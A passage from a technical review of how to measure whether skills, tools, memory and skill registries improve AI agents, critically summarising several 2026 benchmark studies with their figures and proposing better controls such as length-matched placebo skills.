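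The values also depend on what counts as a part. If a skill contains a script, counting the script as a tool instead can shift credit from skills to tools. *SkillShapley* (2026), which calculates values for the individual steps of a skill, points out that removing one step from a tightly linked procedure can make the whole procedure fail, so a step may get a high value just because later steps need it. Similarly, an agent that needs a certain tool to submit its answer will score zero without it, even if the tool does little to help it find the answer.

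Zhang (2026) notes in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that an on/off comparison can support a decision to deploy a skill without revealing what caused the gain. The names and descriptions of skills can change an agent's behaviour even if it never opens one. Taking only the runs in which the agent opened a skill, and comparing each with a run without skills, can show a gain that isn't real. In Zhang's example, skills have no effect and half of all runs succeed with or without them, but the agent happens to open a skill only in runs that succeed. Those runs have a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% for independent runs without skills, so the skill appears to add 50 percentage points.

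### All 32 combinations of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 on/off combinations of five common agent components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a few hundred characters of text in the prompt. The planning text, for instance, told the model to decide before each action what information it still needed.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with 100 questions from each of two tests. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one article, and scores the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The Shapley values below are in points out of 100:

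| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +17.7 | +19.4 |
| Structured reasoning | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Reflection | +0.4 | +6.5 |
| Memory | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Planning | −2.9 | −5.7 |

Tools have the largest value in both columns, but Liu acknowledges that this value includes access to the command for submitting a final answer. The GSM8K values add up to 24.0, which is the full agent's score, so the agent with no components must have scored about zero. A model of this size can solve many such problems, so it probably had no way to submit its answers. The value for tools therefore overstates how much searching and looking things up helped.

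On both tests, the agent with all five components did worse than an agent with fewer. Over ten repetitions of the HotpotQA test, the full agent averaged 17.7 and the agent with only tools averaged 23.3. The tools-only agent scored higher in eight of the ten, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, the best combination was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, with 43% correct. The full agent got 24%, hardly better than tools alone at 22%. The GSM8K results come from a single run of the 100 questions.

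The penalty seems to shrink as models improve. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the best combination scored 44.1 on HotpotQA and the full set scored 37.2, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tools alone scored 39.6 and the full set scored 39.8. Haiku is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the study gives little reason to expect extra components to harm a current model on questions like these, though they may still raise costs without improving accuracy.

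Some components helped or hurt depending on which others were present. On HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning lowered the score by 6.8 points when the agent had only tools, but raised it by 9.4 points when the agent also had planning and reflection. These figures also come from one run per combination, and no single reversal was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

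In Liu's results, a developer who added one component at a time and stopped when the score no longer rose would have found the best setup on both GSM8K and HotpotQA. On GSM8K, adding reflection to tools raises the score from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the highest score. On HotpotQA, the developer would have stopped at tools alone. These results don't support Liu's conclusion that developers can't rely on this method.

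### Better feedback or less room to improve

If a tool gives precise error messages, an agent may correct itself without written advice. Skills would then add less when the tools are more informative, which is a negative interaction. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, propose this interaction to explain why skills help a lot in some fields and little in others.

Their evidence is a reanalysis of 180 runs on 15 computer security exercises, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Every run used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same tools, which returned structured results within seconds. Only the written guidance changed, and each condition had three runs per exercise:

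| Written guidance | Length in tokens | Successful runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal: descriptions of the tools | 591 | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 of 45 | 82.2% |
| Procedures and templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 | 84.4% |
| Both, plus notes on using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% |

The guidance served a similar purpose to a skill, though it was not in the standard skill format and all of it entered the context at the start.

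The pass rate rose by 8.9 points from the first condition to the last, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to +24.6, so the result is consistent with anything from a modest loss to a large gain. Chacko and colleagues' claim that the benefit of skills "collapses" in this field is too strong, because their interval includes both the 16.6-point average in SkillsBench and the 18.9-point average for its seven cybersecurity tasks. They contrast their result with a 51.9-point gain in healthcare, but that figure comes from the February version of SkillsBench, which has been replaced by a version with no healthcare category.

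A high baseline could explain the small uplift equally well. The agent already passed 77.8% of runs with minimal guidance, which left only ten failures to fix. The fullest guidance reduced them to six. That is a normalised gain of 4/10 = 40%, higher than the SkillsBench average of 25.5%. The 40% is very uncertain because there were so few failures, but it doesn't suggest that the guidance was unusually weak. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the high baseline as an explanation.

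Han and colleagues' study of public software skills fits the feedback hypothesis better. Its baseline was almost the same, at 76.6%, but the normalised gain was only about 1.5%. Agents writing software can often run their code and read the errors, so good feedback might have made the skills redundant. Alternatively, the models may already have learned what the skills contained.

The security study can't test the hypothesis directly because it never changed the tools. Chacko and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare structured tool results with raw shell output at several levels of guidance, on a larger set of tasks. If the hypothesis is right, guidance should add more when the output is raw. But guidance could also add more because raw output would probably lower the baseline and leave more room for improvement. In an invented example, guidance raises the pass rate from 78%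 to 87% with structured results and from 50% to 70% with raw output. The uplift more than doubles, but the normalised gain is about 40% in both cases. A better test would use harder tasks and compare only those on which agents without guidance did equally well with either kind of output.

### Scores with and without tools

When developers release a model, they often publish two scores for the same exam, one labelled "no tools" and the other "with tools". The model and the questions are the same for both scores, but the harness, the prompt and the number of steps may change along with the tools, so readers can't tell from the labels alone what the difference measures.

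Several papers describe their comparisons in enough detail to check. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran two kinds of comparison on reasoning problems. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on websites, and *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) tested models on surgical images.

| Comparison | What the agent has "without tools" | What changes besides the tools |
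|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDiana*, model alone against agent | One response, with no harness | The harness and the number of model calls |
| *AlphaDiana*, tools removed | The same harness | Instructions about tools also disappear |
| *The Tool Illusion* | A browser in which it can click and type | The context also contains tool descriptions |
| *How to "train" a surgeon?* | The same task instruction and knowledge base | The prompt adds a neutral notice that tools are available |

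In the first comparison, the model Qwen3.5-27B alone answered 159 of 198 difficult science questions correctly. With each of three harnesses, it correctly answered 8 to 13 questions that it had missed but got 18 to 36 wrong that it had answered correctly alone, so all three agents scored lower than the model. This difference is the effect of the whole agent, including its tools, so it doesn't show the effect of the tools alone.

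The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of tools. On 30 competition mathematics problems with four attempts each, removing the tools from Kimi K2.6 in the OpenCode harness raised the number of correct attempts from 104 to 116 out of 120, though the number of problems solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. In ZeroClaw, another harness, removing tools lowered accuracy in three of four tests. Zhou, Li and colleagues also tested skills on these problems and on science questions, and found that skills improved results in only 2 of 16 comparisons. They varied tools and skills separately, so their results don't show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

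For web agents, even the score "without tools" depends heavily on the setup. Lou and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same set of website tasks in three agent frameworks:

| Framework | Who wrote the tools | Without added tools | With added tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent | People | 36.5% | 49.9% |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 39.2% | 37.4% |
| WALT | GPT-5-mini | 52.9% | 50.9% |

GPT-5's score without added tools varied by 16.4 points across frameworks, more than the largest effect of adding tools. GPT-5 also scored higher in WALT without added tools than in Hybrid-Agent with them. Comparing one framework's score without tools to another's score with them could therefore badly misstate the effect of the tools.

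Tools can also use extra computing time and steps. Zhang discusses an experiment in which Hajimiri and colleagues gave an ordinary web agent 15 steps instead of 10 and shortened its page descriptions. Agents with added modules then often lost their advantage over it. The original comparison is still valid, because the extra computation is part of what a module adds, but a buyer with a fixed budget needs a comparison at equal cost.

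As with skills, the gain from tools can depend on which model wrote them. On one site, GPT-5-nano completed 9.9% of tasks without added tools, 12.1% with tools written by GPT-4o, 16.5% with tools by GPT-5-mini and 17.6% with tools by GPT-5. Lou and colleagues describe this as passing capability from a stronger model to a weaker one. GPT-5-nano's weights did not change, so the difference between 12.1% and 17.6% came from the tools.

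## Letting the agent search an open registry

Unlike an agent in the curated arm, an agent with access to a registry must search for a skill, choose among similar entries and adapt instructions written for a different purpose. It can fail at any of these steps, so a registry usually adds less to an agent's score than a curated skill.

An agent benefits from the right skill only if the search returns it and the agent opens it, so the two rates multiply. Suppose the skill would raise the agent's pass rate by 30 points, the search returns it 70% of the time, and the agent opens it in 60% of those cases. The expected uplift is 30 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 12.6 points, minus any harm from wrong skills the agent opens instead.

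Duplicates make choosing harder because they can fill up a short list of results. In *GitSkills* (2026), a collection of skill files from GitHub, 50.5% of the files are exact copies of another file. But *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found that only 0.52% of records in a snapshot of the SkillsMP registry were identical.

### Searching 34,198 skills

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested agents in stages, from hand-picked skills to an open search. They collected 34,198 real skills from two public directories, skillhub.club and skills.sh, keeping only those with permissive licences and removing duplicates. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, leaving out three with known faults. Three agents attempted each task three times in each setting: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in Qwen-Code.

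They first compared ways of searching:

- Keyword search ranks skills by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.
- Semantic search uses a model that converts texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
- Hybrid search combines the two rankings. By default, a skill's score is 0.5/(60 + its keyword rank) + 0.5/(60 + its semantic rank).

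A direct search uses only the task description as its query. In an *agentic* search, the agent writes its own queries, reads the results and tries again if they look poor. For this test, Liu and colleagues added the curated skills to the collection and measured *recall*, the percentage of a task's curated skills that appeared among the first 3, 5 or 10 results. Claude Opus 4.6 did the agentic searches.

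| Search method | Recall in top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, semantic | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Agentic, keyword | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Agentic, semantic | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Agentic, hybrid, names and descriptions only | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Agentic, hybrid, including full texts | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

With the same semantic search, letting the agent write its own queries raised recall in the top three results by 18.7 points. Searching the full texts as well added little. Liu and colleagues used this combined search for the rest of the study, although it still missed about a third of the curated skills when it returned five results.

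Liu and colleagues also gave the agents a skill for finding skills. It told them to divide the task into parts, search for each part, and prefer skills from popular GitHub repositories. An agent without this guidance might search less well, so the result partly reflects the quality of a skill that people wrote for the experiment.

### Where the gain disappears

These are the pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6:

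| What the agent had | Pass rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | |
| Curated skills, with a free choice of which to load | 51.2% | −4.2 points |
| Curated skills mixed with distractors, normally five skills in total | 43.5% | −7.7 points |
| Five skills from a search of a collection that included the curated ones | 40.1% | −3.4 points |
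| Five skills from a search of the collection without the curated ones | 38.4% | −1.7 points |
| No skills | 35.4% | −3.0 points |

When the agent was forced to load skills, its score rose from 35.4 to 55.4, a gain of 20.0 points. The four steps towards an open search reduced that gain by 4.2, 7.7, 3.4 and 1.7 points, leaving 3.0. This is about a fifth of the 15.8-point gain in the ordinary curated arm, where the agent chooses what to load.

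Claude lost 11.9 points, most of its total loss, while the curated skills were still in its workspace and it didn't need to search, because it didn't open them. It loaded all of a task's curated skills in 49% of runs when it had only those, and in 31% when there were distractors. In the most realistic setting, it opened a skill in 16% of runs. If the other 84% gained nothing, the runs with a skill would have had to gain about 18 points on average to produce the overall uplift of 3.0. That is possible, but 3.0 points is only about eight runs out of 252, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

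The drop at each step also depends on the order of the steps. Removing the curated skills from the collection lowered Claude's score by only 1.7 points, but by then it was making little use of them. The same step caused the largest drop for Kimi K2.5, which scored 38.5% with forced loading, 38.9% with a free choice, 33.5% when it had to search and 19.8% without the curated skills. So Claude's main problem was failing to use good skills that it had, whereas Kimi used them fairly well while they were available.

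Without the curated skills, both weaker models scored below their no-skills baselines. Kimi scored 19.8%, down from 21.8%, and Qwen scored 19.7%, down from 20.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong models ignore irrelevant skills while weaker ones waste effort on them. The loading rates fit this explanation, since Kimi opened a skill in 38% of these runs and Qwen in 55%. But the shortfalls amount to only about five runs out of 252 for Kimi and two for Qwen, so they are weak evidence that searching harmed these models, though the results are good evidence that it didn't help.

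### Rewriting skills before using them

An agent can also rewrite the skills it finds to suit the task. Liu and colleagues call this refinement. The agent reads the task, attempts it with the retrieved skills and judges its own work without seeing the verifier. It then writes new skills that keep what was useful, and makes its real attempt with those.

They tested this on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench wasn't designed around skills and has no curated ones, so it better indicates how much a registry can help with ordinary technical work.

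| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | No skills | Skills found by search | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 50.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44.7% | 44.2% | 49.1% |

Claude gained 7.8 points in total, 3.7 from the search and 4.1 from refinement. The refinement gain is hard to interpret because refinement gives the agent a practice attempt. The prompt told the agent to add knowledge it discovered during that attempt, and this knowledge doesn't come from the registry. To separate the effect of practice from that of the retrieved skills, researchers would need a condition in which the agent practises and writes notes without any retrieved skills, and the published results don't include one.

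The SkillsBench results suggest that practice isn't the whole explanation. With the curated skills in the collection, refinement raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2%. Without them, the score went from 38.4% to 37.9%, although Claude had the same chance to practise. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well the retrieved skills covered each task, from 1 to 5. Claude's skills averaged 4.02 on Terminal-Bench, 4.01 on SkillsBench with the curated skills available, and 3.49 without them. The researchers conclude that refinement amplifies useful material but can't make up for its absence. Kimi is an exception, because its skills scored 3.83 when the curated ones were available, yet refinement lowered its pass rate from 33.5% to 26.7%.

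Refinement is also expensive. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSeek*, rebuilt it in the OpenHands harness and compared it with simpler searches of the same collection, using an 89-task version of SkillsBench. A run's score was the share of the verifier's checks that it passed. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 35.2% |
| Keyword search | 42.0% |
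| SkillSeek, default version | 40.9% |
| SkillSeek, with a different ranking model | 44.2% |
| Agentic search with refinement | 44.2% |

The total cost was $27.41 without skills, $27.54 with the default version of SkillSeek, and $51.30 with refinement. On this evidence, a cheap search is a sensible first choice.

All the methods in the table beat the baseline, but in Liu and colleagues' test the same model gained nothing from an unrefined search of public skills. The two tests used different harnesses, scoring and time limits, so it isn't clear why the results disagree. Yang and colleagues ran each task only once per method. Their default version scored 40.9% here, but what appears to be the same version scored 36.0% in another of their experiments. If the versions are the same, chance alone can move these scores by about 5 points.

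### How useful the published skills are

A poor result from a registry could mean that its skills are bad or that the agent failed to find and use the good ones. Cheng and colleagues came close to measuring the quality of the skills alone. For each of 23 SkillsBench tasks, they gave agents the five retrieved marketplace skills one at a time and told them to use the skill provided. Claude Opus 4.6 had ranked the five by relevance.

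| | GPT-5.5 in Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 36.2% | 29.0% | 17.4% |
| SkillsBench's own skill | 49.3% | 44.9% | 18.8% |
| Top-ranked marketplace skill | 42.0% | 40.6% | 14.5% |
| Average of the five marketplace skills | 40.3% | 39.1% | 16.5% |

On average, the marketplace skills gave GPT-5.5 about 31% of the gain from SkillsBench's own skill and DeepSeek about 64%. Qwen gained little even from SkillsBench's skill. The two stronger agents kept more of the gain than Claude did in Liu and colleagues' open search, which suggests that public skills can be useful if the agent opens them. The comparison is loose, though, because the models and tasks differ and the instruction to use a skill may have had its own effect.

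A relevant skill can leave out the hard part of a task. One task was to clean up laboratory results recorded in different units. The top-ranked skill, medical-unit-converter, could convert between units, but only if the agent knew which unit each value was in. The second-ranked, clinical-data-cleaner, gave instructions for standardising units, removing incomplete rows and using clinical thresholds to spot suspicious values.

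Cheng and colleagues therefore tried ranking skills by the operations they support. A language model listed the operations that each task required and judged whether a skill supported each one fully (1), partly (0.5), not at all (0) or in a way that conflicted with the task (−1). The skill's score was the average:

match = (full + 0.5 × partial − conflicting) / number of operations

Choosing the highest-scoring skill instead of the original first choice raised the pass rate by 4.35 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and by 5.80 for Qwen. These gains are only three or four extra successes out of 69 runs. Cheng and colleagues designed the method after seeing results on these tasks, and they acknowledge that it needs testing on new ones.

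### What happens as the library grows

A larger library is more likely to contain a useful skill, but it also has more wrong ones to choose from. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong skills by giving agents the correct skills for each SkillsBench task plus enough distractors to make a library of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 skills. The agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI and GPT-5.4 in Codex, with five runs per task.

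As the library grew from 5 to 100 skills, *precision* (the share of skills used that were correct) fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The task success rate rose only slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that using exactly the right skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, since related skills can also help.

Much of the fall in precision may be due to browsing, because Jiang and colleagues counted a skill as used if the agent inspected it at all. If a task has two correct skills and the agent inspects 60 of the 100, including both, its precision is 3.3%. In the largest libraries, agents still opened between 54% and 74% of the correct skills. When agents only had to name the skills they would use, their precision fell much less, from 70.0% to 63.7%.

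Similarity between skills caused more trouble than the number of skills. In a separate test, a program picked the skill whose description best matched the task. With 100 skills, it was right 84.1% of the time when the incorrect skills were random and 53.4% when they resembled the correct one.

The library-size experiment had no arm without skills, so the stable success rate doesn't show that the skills helped. The agents might have scored about the same with an empty library. The stable rate is also consistent with Claude's 7.7-point drop when Liu and colleagues added distractors. Jiang and colleagues' smallest library, with five skills, already contained distractors, so most of the drop may already have happened at that size.

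Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) also found, in *EvoHarnessBench*, that library size made little difference. They extracted 42 skills from the instructions of two existing benchmarks and added them to the agent's library in stages, starting with the most widely needed. They gave Codex, running GPT-5, either the growing library or only the skills relevant to each task. On 148 business tasks, the pass rate was 18.9% in both conditions. On 68 tasks from the other benchmark, it was 7.4% with the relevant skills and 8.3% with the growing library. Some agents did slightly worse on earlier tasks as the library grew, with an average loss of at most 4.0%.

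This is weak evidence that agents can cope with large libraries, because GPT-5 invoked almost none of the skills, so their number had little chance to affect it. GPT-5.5 would be a better test, since it invoked 82% of the skills when it had only relevant ones. Ke and colleagues also never changed or removed a skill, and 42 skills are very few compared with a public registry.

Putting every skill into the context doesn't solve the problem of choosing among them. Yang and colleagues tried this with the 192 distinct skills in their version of SkillsBench. The agent did no better than without skills, and its token cost rose by 59%.

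With a very large registry, an agent can search again whenever it gets stuck. *Skill-Venus* (2026), from Ant Group, describes such a system with 965,000 skills. The researchers trained a search model on queries that agents had written while working. Compared with an untrained version, it raised average task scores by 6.3% and reduced the number of searches by 26.4% across three agents. But they generated the tasks from skills in the library and kept only those on which the skills had helped in at least one comparison, so an agent that searched well could always find something useful. That isn't true of ordinary work. *SkillCenter* (2026) separates the question of how well the search works from whether the library covers the task at all.

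### Memory as a second source of help

The notes that many harnesses save between sessions can contain the same sort of advice as a skill. An agent that has already solved a task may not need a skill for it, so the measured uplift depends on what the agent remembers. Here is an invented example:

| | No skill | Curated skill | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Memory on | 48% | 54% | +6 points |

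The skill is equally good in both rows, but an agent with useful notes has less to learn from it.

If testers leave memory on by accident, the order of the runs also affects the results. When the runs without skills come first, the agent can use notes from them in the runs with skills, so testers credit the skill with what the agent learned by practising. Reversing the order raises the baseline and makes the skill look worse. Repeated runs also stop being independent, since the agent can copy from earlier ones.

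Dong and colleagues designed SkillBuffBench to measure these effects. It has three skill conditions:

- no skill
- a curated skill
- an installed library from which the agent chooses for itself

Agents attempt every task in each condition both without memory and with access to memories of earlier successes. The main results will come from the runs without memory, and the other runs will show what memory adds and whether it changes the value of a skill.

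The difference between the curated and automatic conditions measures how much worse the agent does when it has to choose skills itself. Choosing among installed skills is easier than searching a registry, because the harness shows the agent their names and descriptions. The automatic condition is therefore closer to Liu and colleagues' test with distractors than to their open search.

The plan covers four harnesses, with the same 11 models in each. With three skill conditions, two memory settings, four tasks and three repeats, that makes 3,168 runs. No results have appeared yet. Dong and colleagues plan to report bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the tasks. With only four tasks, though, the averages will depend heavily on which ones they chose. They intend to add more tasks.

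### Finding the answers online

An agent that can search the internet may find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. The mildest is a search result that reveals the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. The next is a page with background on the question that narrows down the possible answers. The worst is a page with both the question and its answer, since the agent then only has to copy the answer.

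SkillsMP indexes public skill files from GitHub, where benchmark developers often publish their skills. An agent searching SkillsMP for help with a SkillsBench task could therefore find the curated skill for that task. The registry arm would then partly repeat the curated arm, and its result would overstate what an agent can find for a new problem.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by running the search both with and without the curated skills. Cheng and colleagues excluded any marketplace skill that had the same source address as SkillsBench's skill, or the same text after removing formatting. This catches exact copies, but an edited copy published elsewhere would pass the check.

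SkillBuffBench has stricter rules and, by default, lets an agent connect only to the service that runs its model. The agent may also use other services that its task requires, such as a database of crystal structures, but never the publication the task is based on or the repositories that hold that publication's data. The testers log every network request and discard any run that tries to reach a blocked source. These rules would be hard to apply to an open registry, because testers can't check every skill in advance.

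### A registry that changes between runs

SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, and *Skill-Venus*, published in November, reports over 4.1 million. If a tester ran one model in June and another in November, the second would have about two and a half times as many skills to search. A higher score for the second model could reflect a better model, a better registry or both.

Skills also disappear. *Skills Are Not Islands* reports that only 87.4% of the skills SkillsMP listed on 6 June could be downloaded. The rest had broken links, were in repositories that had been made private, or were unavailable for other reasons. Even if a skill is still available, its position in the search results can change. Liu and colleagues' agents, for example, favoured popular repositories, and popularity changes over time.

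The choice of registry also matters. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found only 6.3% overlap between software engineering skills from four marketplaces, so an agent might find a good skill in one and nothing useful in another.

All the search experiments described here used a saved collection, which avoided these changes. This makes the comparison between arms fair and lets other researchers repeat it, but the results apply only to that collection. Liu and colleagues' collection has 34,198 skills, less than 1% of the number SkillsMP now lists.

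Testers using a live registry could alternate runs with and without access, so that changes in the model or other online services affect both sets of runs equally. They would also need more careful records, including each query, the results it returned and the full text of every skill the agent opened. Other researchers could then give an agent the same skills, even if the original search would now return something different.

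## Checking that the content of a skill matters

Comparing an agent's scores with and without a skill can't confirm that the skill's content caused an improvement, because adding a skill changes several things at once. The context gets longer, often by thousands of tokens. It also gains headings and numbered steps, which may lead the model to work in a more orderly way regardless of their content. Many skills include general advice to plan first and check the result, which a short prompt could also give. Any of these changes could raise the score, or lower it enough to hide a real benefit.

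To check whether a skill's content matters, researchers can give the agent a *control skill*, an irrelevant text of similar length and format. It serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial, where patients may improve just because they took a pill. If the agent gains as much from the control as from the real skill, the real skill's content probably wasn't the reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench has no such control.

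### Splitting an effect into length and content

Yang and Fan (2026) used control skills in a study of web development, *Signal or Noise?*. They took 31 public skills and the 50 projects of an existing benchmark, Web-Bench. Each project has 20 tasks that build on one another, and the agent gets two attempts at each. Of the 1,550 combinations of skill and project, they found 117 in which the skill covered the project's main technology. Four models worked on the projects in those combinations with no skill, with the matching skill, and with a control skill. The control was another of the public skills, on a subject unrelated to the project and within 5% of the matching skill's length.

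The skill's text went directly into the prompt. If agents had instead had to decide whether to open the skill, they might never have opened the irrelevant one, and the control would have tested little more than the effect of its name and description.

With three arms, the total effect splits into two parts:

length effect = control − none

content effect = skill − control

The control's score cancels when the two are added, which leaves skill − none, the ordinary uplift. These are the results in percentage points, counting a task as passed if either attempt succeeded:

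| Model | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Sonnet lost 4.2 points with the matching skills and 3.3 points with the irrelevant ones. The difference due to content is therefore only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Without the irrelevant skills for comparison, the 4.2-point loss would suggest that the matching skills contained bad advice. For Qwen, the content may even have helped slightly, but by less than the extra text hurt.

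GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek lost almost nothing with the irrelevant skills, so most of their loss came from the content. Yang and Fan conclude that the skills' content misled these two models, while the length distracted the other two. The evidence that the content misled GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek is weak, because their content effects are close to Sonnet's −0.9, which Yang and Fan treat as insignificant. Sonnet's average score without skills also varied by 4.4 points across three repetitions, so effects of about one point are hard to distinguish from zero. The two pairs of models differ mainly in the length effect.

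The name "length effect" is also slightly misleading. The control is a real skill for the wrong framework, and a model may lose points by trying to follow its instructions. Shortening the text would not necessarily fix this.

Content mattered much more in some individual cases. On a project to build a widget that refreshes a page when the user pulls it down, Sonnet scored 0% without a skill, 0% with the control and 18% with the matching skill, so the content effect was 18 points and the length effect was zero. Without the skill, Sonnet created an empty element that took up no space on the page, which failed the test because it counted as invisible. The skill included advice to give such elements both text and an explicit visibility setting. Sonnet did so on its second attempt and passed.

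In another project, the skill's advice lowered the average score from 55% to 40%, entirely because of one run out of three. A heading and a button both contained the words "Create Blog", which broke the test. Without the skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and carried on. The skill recommended naming buttons after their action, so with it Sonnet chose "Create Blog Post", which still clashed with the heading, and the run ended there. Similar mistakes may explain why the losses were largest on easy tasks, where agents can usually recover from a first error if they are free to try something else.

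Yang and Fan also removed parts of skills to see which mattered. They used five pairs of skill and project in which the skill had helped at least two of the models. Removing the rules about what not to do lowered the score by 3.1 points, but the 95% interval for that drop runs from −3.3 to +9.8, which includes zero. Removing the positive rules or the example code made almost no difference on average. A second test gave a stronger result (p = 0.008), but it counted every task separately, even though a failure early in a project can also make the agent fail later tasks.

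### What a null result covers

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) used a control matched even more closely in length. The study had 56 tasks in four areas: cleaning data, querying databases, statistical analysis and reporting. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each area. The control skills were instructions for setting up office supplies, with the same layout as the real skills and a token count within 1% of theirs. Nine model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted every task three times in each arm.

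The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the full skill and 66.9% with the office-supply text. The total effect of −0.8 points is the sum of a length effect of −1.4 (office-supply text versus no skill) and a content effect of +0.6 (full skill versus office-supply text). All three effects could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the content effect runs from −2.2 to +3.4 points, which rules out a large average benefit from these four skills but not a small one.

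This null result doesn't extend to skills written by experts, because a model wrote each of the tested skills in a single session and nobody edited them. Skills that a model writes for itself are a separate case. Each tested skill covered 14 different tasks, so its advice had to be general. Huang's study didn't test a carefully written skill, so it isn't clear whether one would have raised the scores. Many of the tasks left little chance of that, because without skills the models passed 28 of them more than 80% of the time and 11 of them less than 30% of the time. The models also gave a single response without tools, so the result may not hold for agents that can run their code and correct it.

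The control can also test explanations. In data cleaning, the pass rate fell from 57.1% without a skill to 50.8% with one. Huang suggests that the skill's general rules conflicted with the instructions for particular tasks. In one case, the instructions were to fill in missing ages with the median, but the model followed the skill's rule and copied the previous value instead. Such conflicts happened, but they can't explain most of the fall, because the office-supply text contained nothing about missing data and still lowered the pass rate to 52.4%. This drop is 4.7 of the 6.3 points, and the other 1.6 points amount to two results out of 126.

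Another of Huang's tests also suggests that conflicts between the task's requirements and the skill's advice were not the main problem. Adding an instruction to put the requirements first raised the data-cleaning score only from 50.8% to 51.6%.

### Tasks the model can already do, and tasks it can't

The study that introduced the *SkillCenter* library gave four models programming and data-processing tasks, again with a single response and no tools. In one arm, the models received the three skills whose titles best matched the task in a keyword search. In another, they received three irrelevant skills of similar length.

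| Model | Tasks | No skill | Keyword search | Irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93% | 92% | 93% |

The models never passed more tasks with the search results than with irrelevant skills. Haiku passed 77 fewer tasks with the search results than with no skill, but it passed 57 fewer with the irrelevant skills, so about three quarters of the loss was unrelated to what the search found. The models could already do most of these tasks, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also excluded subject areas in which a model passed no tasks without skills, where a good skill would have had the most room to help.

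They then built tasks that no model could solve from its own knowledge. Each task depended on an invented rule, such as a custom checksum, that appeared only in one skill. Models scored 0% with no skill, with irrelevant skills and with keyword search. With the correct skill, Haiku scored 72% and the other three models scored between 98% and 100%.

A smaller test used real skills from the library. Its 18 tasks required details of particular scientific studies, such as the dose of a reagent. The correct skill raised the scores from 0% to between 61% and 78%, while irrelevant skills and keyword search again left them at 0%. The correct skills were in the library this time, but the search covered only titles and returned unrelated material, including a recipe for the machine-learning software TensorFlow.

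The correct skill was therefore decisive only when the model lacked the knowledge. This is partly by design, since the model could not have answered correctly from a text that left out the invented rule. The tests show that the models can read a skill and apply it, so the correct-skill arm serves as a *positive control*, an arm in which the help should work. Unlike Huang's study, *SkillCenter* had a positive control, but it used different tasks from the general comparison, so it doesn't show that a better skill could have raised scores in that comparison.

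### What the control should contain

A placebo skill used as a control can turn out to be useful. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) presents a test that registries can use to decide which skills to list. The test admits a skill if an agent does reliably better with it than without it. In trials with Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the test rejected every placebo except one, which contained general advice about the same activity and had raised the pass rate. The test was right to admit that placebo because it helped, but its useful content would have made it a poor control.

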